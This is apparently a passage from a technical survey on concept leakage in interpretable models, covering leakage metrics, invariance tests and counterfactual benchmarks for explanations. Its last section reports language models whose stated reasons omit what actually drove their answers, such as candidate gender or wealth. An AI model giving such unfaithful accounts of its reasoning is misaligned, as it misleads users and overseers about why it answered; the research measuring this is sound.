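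They also ran a version of the experiment on handwritten digits, training the models only on 4s and 5s and then using the two concept features to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The table gives leakage on the same scale as before, 2 × |accuracy − ½|.

| Model | Position in dSprites | Odd or even digits |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 80% | about 28% |
| GlanceNet without the rejection step | 98% | about 30% |
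| GlanceNet | negligible | about 2% |

If the two corners are equally common, the bottleneck model's 90% accuracy implies a Λ of at least 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. The GlanceNet without the rejection step has 99% accuracy, which implies at least 0.92 bits. These figures apply to corners the encoders never saw in training, and Λ could be quite different under a q that kept objects near the centre.

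The GlanceNet's low leakage scores do not show that its features are free of leaked information. The experimenters assigned a random label to each image the model rejected, and it rejected almost all of the dSprites test images and about 85% of the digits. This would reduce the measured leakage whatever the features contained. If the classifier had a leakage of 30% on every digit and 85% of its answers were replaced with random labels, the leakage would drop to about 4.5%. The paper reports that the two corners are separable in the GlanceNet's features. Rejection is therefore useful for preventing the model from acting on leaked information in unfamiliar images, but a test of the features alone would still detect the leakage.

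The rejection step fits the GlanceNets paper's explanation of leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe leakage there as a kind of domain shift, in which some factors are nearly constant during training but vary at test time. They add that more concept supervision cannot solve the problem when these factors are statistically dependent on the ones that vary during training, because features that match the supervised factors more closely also carry more information about the others. Their later definition is broader and includes leakage in images like those the model was trained on. Rejection helps little with such images, because a model that accepts at least 90% of its training images will accept most images like them.

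### Tails and fur

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the best-known example of leakage in familiar images. A model has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "tail" and "fur". Both animals have both, so the true concept values are useless for the task. But the encoder outputs probabilities, and it might give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats (say, 0.99 and 0.97) and the reverse for dogs. A label predictor that compares the two numbers can then classify the animals accurately, even though the explanation includes only tails and fur.

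Havasi and colleagues attribute this to using continuous values for concepts that are either present or absent. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) similarly associate leakage with soft concept labels, which are the probabilities themselves, rather than hard ones, which are the probabilities rounded to yes or no by a threshold. In the example, rounding would turn all four numbers into 1, leaving no differences for the label predictor to use.

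Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is a failure of content-style separation. Cats and dogs must differ in some further factor, such as the shape of the muzzle. If this factor can change independently of tail and fur, and the "tail" and "fur" features are properly separated from it, then those features contain no information about it and cannot distinguish the animals, even if they are continuous. The corollary extends the argument to the case where the further factor is itself one of the named concepts, which is the setting Havasi and colleagues originally considered.

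This reply is correct, but it does little more than restate that the features leaked. Features that satisfy separation have a Λ of 0, so any leakage involves a failure of separation, whatever its cause. The reply does not explain why the encoder put information about the animal into those features, or how it did so despite the concept labels. Continuous values do explain how it could, because the labels only constrain which side of the threshold a value falls on.

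The two accounts also give partly the same cause. Havasi and colleagues list an insufficient concept set as one of the problems they address. Tail and fur cannot separate cats from dogs, so the label predictor benefits from any other information in the features. In the reply by Marconato and colleagues, this information comes from a factor that the "tail" and "fur" features should not encode.

Continuous values are neither sufficient nor necessary for leakage. The pure feature would still contain only the shape if it were stored as a real number. A hard feature, on the other hand, can leak if its mistakes depend on the position. Suppose a yes-or-no "square" feature misses a fifth of the squares on the right but is otherwise always correct. If a fair coin sets the position, the feature equals 1 in 50% of the images on the left and 40% of those on the right. A predictor can use this difference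 to guess the side with 55% accuracy, and Λ is about 0.007 bits. This is small compared with the leaky feature's 0.278 bits, but rounding the leaky feature at 0.75 would remove its leakage completely.

A developer could measure how much the continuous values contribute to leakage in a real model by comparing Λ before and after rounding the features. This comparison only makes sense for concepts that are naturally yes or no, because rounding a feature such as "size" would also remove most of the information about size that it is supposed to contain.

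## How the test differs from observational probing

To measure Λ, a tester trains a predictor on frozen features. Researchers were already training such predictors on naturally occurring data before Marconato and colleagues defined Λ. Predictors trained on such data are called *observational probes*. To use one to check whether a "shape" feature encodes position, the tester collects ordinary images, labels each with the object's position and runs the frozen encoder on them. The tester then trains a classifier to predict the position from the feature and compares its accuracy on held-out images with that of always guessing the more common position. The interventional test follows the same steps, but uses images in which the tester has set the position independently of the shape.

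If a probe predicts an object's position from a feature better than chance, the feature and the position are statistically dependent in the images tested. But to judge an explanation, we need to know whether the feature would change if the object moved and kept its shape. In this section, we say a feature leaks position if its distribution changes when we change the object's position and hold its shape fixed.

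### A false alarm and a miss

In the two-factor example, the pure feature M = S leaks nothing. But a probe trained on the illustrators' images learns to predict "right" for a square and "left" for an ellipse, and is correct 90% of the time. Knowing the shape reduces the uncertainty about position from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the feature carries 0.531 bits about position, all of which come from the illustrators' habits.

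The leaky feature M = S + 0.5P′ also reveals the shading, which indicates the correct side in 80% of images, but this does not make the probe more accurate. Of all squares, 18% are on the right with shading that wrongly indicates the left, and 8% are on the left with shading that correctly indicates it. The right is therefore still the better guess when a square's shading indicates the left, so the best probe does not use the shading and its accuracy stays at 90%.

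Probe accuracy therefore makes the pure feature look leaky and cannot distinguish it from the feature that does leak. After the fair coin toss, the accuracies were 50% for the pure feature and 80% for the leaky one. Scoring the probe by its probabilities helps somewhat, because the leaky feature carries 0.636 bits about the position in natural images. But a tester cannot tell from this number alone that 0.531 of those bits would be there without any leak.

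Researchers who probe language models have worried more about a different error, which is to attribute to the model's representations what a flexible probe has learned by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the label from the model's representation of the word. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

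A control task does not prevent the false alarm. If a coin toss assigns a control label to each image in the two-factor example, no probe can predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. The probe of the pure feature then has a high selectivity of 40 percentage points, even though the feature leaks nothing. Selectivity measures how much the probe can learn without help from the features, but this probe has learned a real correlation.

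### The first evidence of leakage

Early work on leakage also used methods other than probes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) used methods that show which parts of an input a model responds to, and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. They suspected that joint training caused leakage and recommended training the encoder without the task label. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) summarise the paper as finding that independent training works best and that joint and sequential training both tend to encode extra information. However, independent and sequential training both train the encoder on the concept labels alone, so any difference between them must come from what the label predictor learns to do with the features.

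The digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues was a reply to this recommendation, since it found leakage under sequential training. They also ran a test in which the false alarm could not occur. They drew three independent random numbers, defined three concepts by whether each number was positive, and jointly trained a bottleneck model to predict whether at least two of the numbers were positive. The model had features for only two of the concepts, yet its AUC was 0.999. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. A network trained on the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875, the highest possible AUC using only those values.

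Each of the two features predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Because the concepts were independent by construction, pure features would have given 0.5. This was an ordinary probe on ordinary samples, but its result can be interpreted in the same way as that of a test after an intervention.

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained a *concept whitening* model, which removes correlations between its features during training, with the concepts "is the number 1", "is the number 2" and "is the number 3", and could still predict each concept from any of the features. They correctly point out that uncorrelated features can still share information. But the concepts themselves are dependent, because a digit that is a 1 cannot be a 2. If all ten digits are equally common, even a perfect "is the number 1" feature predicts "is the number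 2" with an AUC of 0.56, so only a higher AUC would be evidence of leakage.

### A leak that natural data conceal

Correlation in the data can also hide a leak completely. Let the factors now vary continuously, so that S is how elongated an object is and P is how far to the right it is. Both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. More elongated objects tend to be further right, with a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder computes

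M = S − 0.9P

In natural images, the covariance of M with the position is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Gaussian variables like these are independent if they are uncorrelated, so no probe, however flexible, can predict anything about the position from M. Yet moving an object one unit to the right lowers M by 0.9.

If the tester sets the position independently of the elongation, using the same bell curve, the variance of M is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, of which 1 would remain if the position were known. Λ is therefore ½ log₂ 1.81 = 0.428 bits. The best accuracy in guessing whether the object is to the right of centre rises from 50% to 73%.

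This feature could easily arise in practice. A linear regression of S on P predicts 0.9P, so M is what remains of the elongation after subtracting that prediction. A developer who starts with the pure feature S might find that a probe can predict position from it, and subtract the predictable part to erase the position information. The probe can then no longer predict position, but the feature, which did not respond to position before the subtraction, now responds to it strongly.

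The subtraction makes the feature a worse measure of elongation. Its correlation with S in natural images falls from 1 to 0.44, so checking concept accuracy would reveal a problem.

### Subtracting what the concept itself reveals

A natural correction for the false alarm is to compare the feature with the true concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define two leakage scores in this way. One concerns information about the task label and the other concerns information about other concepts. In the compact form that Espinosa Zarlenga gives, the feature Mᵢ named after concept Cᵢ leaks if

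I(Mᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y) or I(Mᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

where Y is the task label and Cⱼ is another concept. To apply the comparison to the two-factor example, let Y be the position. The pure feature has an excess of 0.531 − 0.531 = 0 bits and the leaky one has an excess of 0.636 − 0.531 = 0.105 bits. Both results are right, at least about whether there is a leak.

The comparison misses the leakage in the cancelling feature S − 0.9P. The feature carries no information about the position in natural images, while the true elongation carries 1.198 bits, so the difference is −1.198 bits. Parisini and colleagues set negative differences to zero and interpret them as a sign that the model has learned the concept poorly, which is true of this feature.

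An identity from information theory shows when this can happen:

I(M; P) − I(S; P) = I(M; P | S) − I(S; P | M)

The first term on the right is the information the feature adds about the position when the shape is already known. The second is the information about the position that the shape carries and the feature lacks. The excess is the first term minus the second, so missing information can offset leaked information. If the feature determines the shape exactly, the second term is zero and the excess equals the first term.

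The offset can occur without a finely tuned subtraction. For example, one feature from the previous section equals the shape in all images on the left but is wrong in a random fifth of those on the right. Its concept accuracy is 90%. In the illustrators' images, it carries 0.334 bits about the position, while the true shape carries 0.531, so the clipped excess is 0. But someone who already knows the shape can tell from the feature's mistakes that the object is on the right, so the feature adds 0.050 bits about the position.

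Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a similar comparison with accuracy in place of information. They define leakage as

Λ_acc = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from the true concepts, 0)

They credit the definition to Marconato and colleagues and note that they have replaced the classification loss with accuracy. They don't mention that they also remove the intervention from the formula and change the baseline from one that ignores the features to a predictor that is given the true concepts.

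The new baseline suits their purpose because their label is the model's actual task label, which the concepts are supposed to help predict. A model that beats the best predictor from the true concepts must be getting information from somewhere else. But a model can also get information from elsewhere without beating that predictor. In the two-factor example, when the task is to predict the position, the leaky feature and the true shape both give 90% accuracy, so Λ_acc is 0. If a fair coin set the position, the same formula would give 80% − 50% = 30 percentage points.

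### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, introduced two scores that many later papers use. For the *oracle impurity score* (OIS), they train a separate probe for each pair of concepts, to predict concept j from the feature for concept i. The AUCs of these probes form a table with k rows and k columns, where k is the number of concepts. They make a second table with the true value of concept i in place of its feature. Then

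OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the tables)

The second table corrects for natural correlation. To apply the score to the two-factor example, the tester has to treat position as a second concept with a perfect feature. A probe predicts the position from the true shape with an AUC of 0.90 and from the leaky feature with an AUC of 0.954. The other entries match in both tables, so the OIS is 0.054 for the leaky feature and 0 for the pure one. AUC detects a leak that accuracy misses because AUC depends on how the probe ranks the images, and the shading improves the ranking. If a fair coin set the position, the AUCs would be 0.5 and 0.8, and the OIS would be 0.3.

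Squaring the differences discards their sign, so the OIS also rises when a feature lacks information that the true concept has. The cancelling feature would therefore get a bad score, but a feature that outputs random noise, which leaks nothing, would have the same entry for position. The individual entries are also useful when there are many concepts, because of the factor 2/k. In a model with 112 concepts, a single feature that perfectly reveals one unrelated concept raises the OIS from 0 to only 0.009.

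The *niche impurity score* (NIS) is meant to detect information spread over several features. For each concept, the tester sets aside the features whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold and tries to predict the concept from the rest. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the remaining features are useless for prediction.

Unlike the OIS, this score does not compare the features with the true concepts. In the two-factor example with the best possible classifiers, the pure shape and position features score 0.58, and the excess over 0.5 is due entirely to the illustrators' habits. Replacing the pure shape feature with the leaky one leaves the score at 0.58. The leaky feature predicts position better, but it also correlates more strongly with position, so the tester sets it aside over a wider range of thresholds.

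Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on handmade features for five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. A pure feature was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. For the impure features, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slots and chose the slot according to the values of the other four concepts. Each impure feature therefore still identified its own concept without error, but it also determined the other four.

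| Score | Pure features | Impure features |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The last two rows show established disentanglement scores, which the change barely affects. The impure features contain information in small differences, as S + 0.01P′ does, and a nonlinear probe can find it. This gives the probe an advantage over IRS with averages.

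In another experiment, they trained a model on a version of dSprites in which each training image had a background colour that matched its class 75% of the time. On test images without these colours, the model predicted the concepts about as well as an ordinary model but performed poorly on the task, and it had higher impurity scores. They conjecture that its features encode the background colour. This is plausible, but background colour was not among the labelled concepts, so neither score measured it directly. A tester could measure it by changing the background colours and checking whether the features change.

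*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compares the two approaches directly. It studies *locality*, the requirement that a feature depend only on the part of the image where its concept appears. On images of two objects, the OIS and NIS did not distinguish models with little locality leakage from models with a lot, and indicated that none leaked. Tests that altered the images and observed the features did distinguish them. The paper treats the two kinds of metric as complementary because a feature can respond to the wrong part of an image without revealing another concept's value.

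Parisini and colleagues also criticise the OIS and NIS. They judge leakage scores by how well the scores predict how a model's accuracy changes when someone overwrites its features with the correct concept values, and they report that their own scores are more reliable by this standard than the earlier ones. They also find that models with the same accuracy can differ in leakage. The comparison supports using their scores to predict these changes in accuracy, but it does not test whether the scores detect every feature that responds to a nuisance factor. Galliamov and colleagues still use the OIS and NIS to measure leakage.

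### Giving the probe the true concept

Comparing two separate quantities misses the cancelling feature, but a probe that receives both the feature and the true concept can detect it. S and M = S − 0.9P together determine the position exactly, as P = (S − M)/0.9, so the conditional information I(M; P | S) reveals the leak.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage as this conditional information, with the task label in place of P. The paper estimates leakage with two classifiers, as Almudévar and colleagues did on MPI3D.

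They tested the measure on artificial data, using a formula for the features that let them control how much extra information went in. They compared 30 levels of leakage in each setting. The estimates generally fell as the built-in leakage did, which checks the trend but not the size of any one estimate. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Random forests were the least reliable estimators, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was the most reliable. In a preliminary experiment with trained bottleneck models, the estimated leakage fell as they gave more weight to concept errors during training.

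The table below shows the measures for the three features, with position as the label. For the cancelling feature, the accuracies are for guessing whether the object is right of centre.

| Measure | S | S + 0.5P′ | S − 0.9P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Information in natural images | 0.531 bits | 0.636 bits | 0 |
| Excess accuracy over the true concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
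| Excess information over the true concept | 0 | 0.105 bits | 0 |
| Conditional information given the concept | 0 | 0.105 bits | unlimited |
| Λ after an independent intervention | 0 | 0.278 bits | 0.428 bits |

The conditional measure gives "unlimited" because P is continuous and the probe can recover P to any precision. Of the measures in the table that use natural images, only the conditional measure gives zero for the pure feature and a positive value for both leaky features.

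The size of the conditional measure still depends on the natural correlation between shape and position. If the two agree in half of the images, the leaky feature scores 0.278 bits. At 90% agreement it scores 0.105 bits, and at 99% only 0.012. With perfect agreement, the shape determines the position, so any feature scores 0. The encoder is the same in all these cases, so moving an object by hand would change its output by the same amount.

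Coarse concept labels can also reintroduce the false alarm. Suppose a feature gives the exact elongation S, and the label records only whether the object is more elongated than average. The feature then predicts position better than the label does, because position correlates with the exact elongation. With a correlation of 0.9, the conditional measure and the excess information are both about 0.65 bits, even though the feature depends only on elongation. If the tester sets position independently, both fall to 0. This problem can arise in real bottleneck models, whose features are often continuous while the labels are yes or no.

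### Independence matters more than the source of the images

Natural data can be useful and edited images can be unreliable, because what matters is which quantity the tester estimates. The three-concept experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues involved no interventions, but the factors were independent and the probe gave the right answer. When factors are correlated, reweighting the samples, as Suter and colleagues do, can sometimes recover the interventional quantity.

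Conversely, setting a factor by hand does not help if the tester reproduces the natural correlation. Suppose an editor moves every object in the two-factor example but, to keep the pictures realistic, puts 90% of the squares on the right and 90% of the ellipses on the left. A probe can still predict position from the pure feature with 90% accuracy.

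## Whether the predictor uses the hidden information

A label predictor may ignore some of the information that the encoder puts into a feature. Suppose two models share the encoder that produces the leaky feature M = S + 0.5P′ and differ only in their label predictors. The *shape predictor* gives a positive output when M is above 0.75, which is exactly when the object is a square. The *shading predictor* gives a positive output when M is 0.5 or 1.5, which is exactly when P′ is 1. If an editor moves every object from the left to the right and keeps its shape, the share of positive outputs stays the same with the shape predictor but rises from 20% to 80% with the shading predictor. Λ is 0.278 bits in both models because it depends only on the features.

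Some accounts of leakage don't distinguish between models that use the leaked information and models that only contain it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), in which Parisini and colleagues define their scores, describes a leaking model as one that relies on the leaked information for its prediction. This description fits the model with the shading predictor but not the one with the shape predictor, which has the same leak but doesn't use it.

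The table adds two more label predictors for the same feature. Each number is a change in the share of positive outputs.

| Positive output when | Moving objects from left to right | Turning ellipses into squares | Right compared with left in unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is above 0.75 (shape predictor) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| M is 0.5 or 1.5 (shading predictor) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| M is 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
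| always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is misleading in the same way as an observational probe. In the unaltered images, the shape predictor's output differs most between right and left, although moving an object never changes that output.

### Two conditions for reliance

We can say that a model relies on the named concepts as its explanation claims if it meets two conditions:

- **Invariance:** with the concepts held fixed, interventions on the nuisance factors leave the output unchanged.
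- **Response:** interventions on the concepts change the output as the explanation says.

The explanation "positive, because the object is a square" implies that an ellipse would have received a negative output and that the position made no difference. Both claims are correct for the shape predictor and wrong for the shading predictor. For the predictor that requires M to be 1.5, the explanation is only partly correct, since that predictor needs both a square and the right shading.

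The always-positive predictor shows why invariance is not enough. Its output never changes, so it passes every test of invariance, but "because the object is a square" is still false because shape has no influence on the output. Only the response condition detects this. An explanation that gave every concept a weight of zero would meet both conditions, and it would be correct. The response condition is not enough on its own either. If a model's score is S + P′, turning an ellipse into a square raises the score by 1, as a weight of 1 for shape implies, but moving the object to the right raises it too, by 0.6 on average.

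*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests, called sensitivity and invariance, for explanations that attribute an emotion to facial muscle movements. Checking whether measured effects match an explanation also requires a margin of error, because they rarely match exactly. The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation's relevance scores to predict the observed effects of interventions within a stated tolerance.

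For a single image, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use the *probability of sufficiency*. Given an ellipse with a negative output, this is the probability that the output would have been positive if the object had been a square:

P(Ŷ = 1 after do(S = 1) | S = 0, Ŷ = 0)

The probability of sufficiency is 1 for the shape predictor and 0 for the shading predictor. For the predictor that requires M to be 1.5, it is 0.26. This is lower than the 0.5 in the table because the table averages over all images, whereas this probability is for an ellipse, which is probably on the left and therefore probably has the wrong shading. Bjøru and colleagues also include a variable for noise and unknown factors that influence the image. The probability of sufficiency covers only changes to the concepts, so a tester would have to check invariance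 to those factors separately.

### Invariance for each image

The invariance condition closely resembles *counterfactual invariance*, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced to formalise stress tests. A stress test alters a part of the input that shouldn't matter, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checks whether the prediction changes. Let F(x) = f(g(x)) be the whole model, and let X(v) be the image that would have existed if the nuisance factors had been v and everything else had been the same. F is counterfactually invariant if, for practically every image,

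F(X(v)) = F(X(v′)) for all v and v′

Requiring each image's output to stay the same when V changes is stricter than requiring the same share of positive outputs after do(V = v) and do(V = v′). Suppose a random half of the images carry a faint watermark that the tester doesn't know about. A predictor gives a positive output if the object is on the right and there is no watermark, or if it is on the left and there is one. Half of the outputs are positive whether the editor puts the objects on the left or the right, but moving the object to the other side in any one image reverses that image's output. An explanation that leaves out position is wrong for every image, but the error can't be detected by comparing averages.

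A similar question arises for the shading predictor, because the shading is wrong in 20% of images. If each image keeps its error when the object moves, every output changes, with 80% going from negative to positive and 20% going the other way. If moving the object produces a new random error, 32% of the outputs stay the same. The share of positive outputs rises by 0.6 in both cases, so a tester has to know whether each image keeps its error to determine how many individual explanations are wrong.

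Veitch and colleagues also derive patterns that counterfactually invariant predictors must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on the causal structure. If the true label helps cause the image, the output must be independent of the nuisance factor among images with the same label. In the two-factor example, if the task is to recognise squares, the shape predictor passes because it is positive for all squares on either side. The shading predictor fails because it is positive for 80% of the squares on the right and 20% of those on the left. The watermark predictor also passes, because it is positive for half of the images of each shape on each side. The pattern is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, so it can only rule predictors out.

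Training can also enforce invariance too strongly. Veitch and colleagues describe an over-regularised predictor that returns the same label for every input. This is the always-positive predictor, produced by training.

Another formulation uses symmetries, meaning transformations that leave something unchanged. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define *task leakage* as the input explaining the label better than the concepts alone can, or I(Y; X | C) > 0. They also describe it as a transformation of the input that changes the label but not the concepts. In their example, altering the pixels of a picture of an apple leaves the concepts "red" and "edible" unchanged, but the object is no longer an apple. Their formula for this omits the requirement that the label change, which has to be taken from the example. A transformation that does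 nothing therefore satisfies the formula even in a model without leakage.

With that requirement added, moving an object is one such transformation, and a model meets the invariance condition if none of these transformations changes its output. The information version gives the same result in the two-factor example if Y is the model's output and C is the true shape, since I(Y; X | C) is then 0 for the shape predictor and 0.83 bits for the shading predictor. But if C stood for the features, I(Y; X | C) would be 0 in every bottleneck model, because the image can affect the output only through the features.

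Barbiero and colleagues define *concept invariance* for the encoder too. For example, rotating an image should not change the value of "red". If the features are invariant to every nuisance factor, the model meets the invariance condition with any label predictor. A model can also meet the condition without invariant features, as the shape predictor does with a leaky feature.

### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

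Testing the response condition requires knowing how much the output actually changes. In 2019, Yash Goyal and colleagues proposed the *causal concept effect* (CaCE) as a measure of this. For a change in concept C from c to c′, it is

CaCE = E[F(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[F(X) | do(C = c)]

The individual version, ICaCE, compares the output for one input with the output for its counterfactual. An explanation method also implies an effect for each change, so a tester can score it by how far its estimates are from the measured effects.

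The counterfactual inputs are difficult to obtain. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write them. The crowdworkers took 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable and rewrote each one so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts. Each text also received five ratings, which provided a label for each aspect and an overall score from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most raters agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

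With these ratings, we can compare an aspect's effect on people with its effect on a model. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict the number of stars. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
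| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, although a change in service affects BERT about 45% more strongly than it affects people. A faithful explanation of BERT has to reproduce the right-hand column, including this larger effect of service. An explanation that matched the human ratings instead would misdescribe the model, even though it might seem more sensible.

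To score an explanation method, they average the distance between the measured and the estimated effects over all pairs of texts x and x′ that differ in one aspect:

ICaCE-Error = average of Dist( F(x′) − F(x), estimated effect )

They use three distances. One compares only the direction of the effects, another only their size, and the third compares both.

A simple baseline beat almost all the established methods, including TCAV. To estimate how the model's output would change if the food in a review were bad, the baseline finds a different review whose predicted aspect labels match those of the edited text, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. It did better partly because it uses information about which change is being tested, whereas TCAV does not receive even whether the food gets better or worse. But CONEXP also uses this information, and it still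 did worse than the baseline. CONEXP compares the average output for all reviews with good food to the average for all reviews with bad food. This is the same kind of comparison as the last column of the first table, and it goes wrong in the same way if restaurants with good food also tend to have good service.

### Counterfactuals from an explicit causal model

Human edits are expensive, and the people who write them can only guess what the reviewer would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) avoids this by generating the original texts. It specifies a structural causal model with at least eight concepts and draws values from it. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, an invented author and a template based on text of the same kind. The three datasets are nurses' interviews with human resources, medical forum posts and job applicants' personal statements, from which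 the models under test predict workplace violence, the disease and the applicant's quality, respectively.

To make a counterfactual, they set one concept to a new value and recompute every concept that depends on it, keeping the original random noise, author and template. GPT-4o then writes the text again at a temperature of zero, so that the same inputs always produce the same text. Otherwise the two texts would also differ by chance, the same problem that the shading errors caused above. The result is 3,247 pairs of texts, each about 310 to 350 words long.

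Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. Their error distance is the mean of CEBaB's three distances. They add *order-faithfulness*, which measures how often an explanation correctly identifies which of two concept changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. An explanation can do well on this measure even if all its estimates are ten times too large, so the measure suits methods whose scores have no natural unit. The table shows averages for some of the methods.

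| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general-purpose sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The matching methods work like the CEBaB baseline but differ in how they choose the substitute text. The best one did especially well on DeBERTa-v3, itself an encoder fine-tuned on the task, with an order-faithfulness of 0.88, compared with 0.70 on GPT-4o. Counterfactuals written by a language model ordered the effects about as well as random guessing would if there were no ties, although they had beaten matching in earlier work on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits that CEBaB uses as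 its reference, but that these edits differ from what the original text-generating process would have produced. The ranking of explanation methods therefore depends on where the reference counterfactuals come from.

The two benchmarks also measure different effects. The crowdworkers changed one aspect and held the others fixed. In LIBERTy, changing a concept can also change everything downstream of it. In the data on job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality only through factors such as education and work experience, so changing the gender in the causal model can change the education in the text. A screening model that uses only education would show an effect of gender, even though it would pass a test that changed the gender and held the education fixed. LIBERTy's effects are the right reference for a concept's total influence, but they do not test the invariance condition.

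Neither benchmark measures the effects of factors outside its list of concepts. LIBERTy's invented authors and templates, for example, stay the same within each pair, so a model might respond strongly to an author's hobbies without that effect appearing in the scores. To include the invariance condition, a tester could change such factors separately and compare the measured effect with zero, which is the effect an explanation implies for any factor it leaves out.

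Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how strongly each model reacts to demographic concepts. They report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, the two language models they did not fine-tune, are less sensitive to these concepts, and they attribute this to training meant to reduce bias. The data on nurses support the claim of lower sensitivity for age, where GPT-4o scores 0.30 and the effect in the causal model is 1.15. For race, however, GPT-4o scores 0.72, which is above the causal model's 0.48 and the highest of the five models.

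Causal concept effects are also used for video. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input and measures how a detector's output changes. The generator is not trained against the detectors, so the same altered videos can be used to compare several detectors.

### The reasons that language models state

Large language models often explain their answers in words. The concept set of such an explanation is whatever it mentions as a reason, and anything else in the question is a nuisance factor. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chooses between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, traits and skills. When the experimenters swapped only the candidates' genders, so that the woman now had the age, traits and skills first given to the man,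 it still chose the woman 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender.

Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. A language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions of the question that change or remove one concept. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed and the original questions. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that indicate that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two effects across the concepts in a question. Since a question contains only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information across questions to stabilize the estimates.

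They applied this to 30 questions from a test for social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5 has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking, and all three models are now old.

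One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the experimenters removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that mentioning social identity contributed to its refusal to choose, probably because of safety training, and that its explanations concealed this. The explanations fail both conditions because they omit a factor that changed the answer and cite one that had little effect.

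Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close to the always-positive predictor on this question. It kept answering "undetermined" whatever the experimenters changed, and all three concepts had an effect of 0.03. Its faithfulness score is 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. This score is a correlation, which means very little when one of the quantities barely varies, and it would be undefined for a model that never changed its answer.

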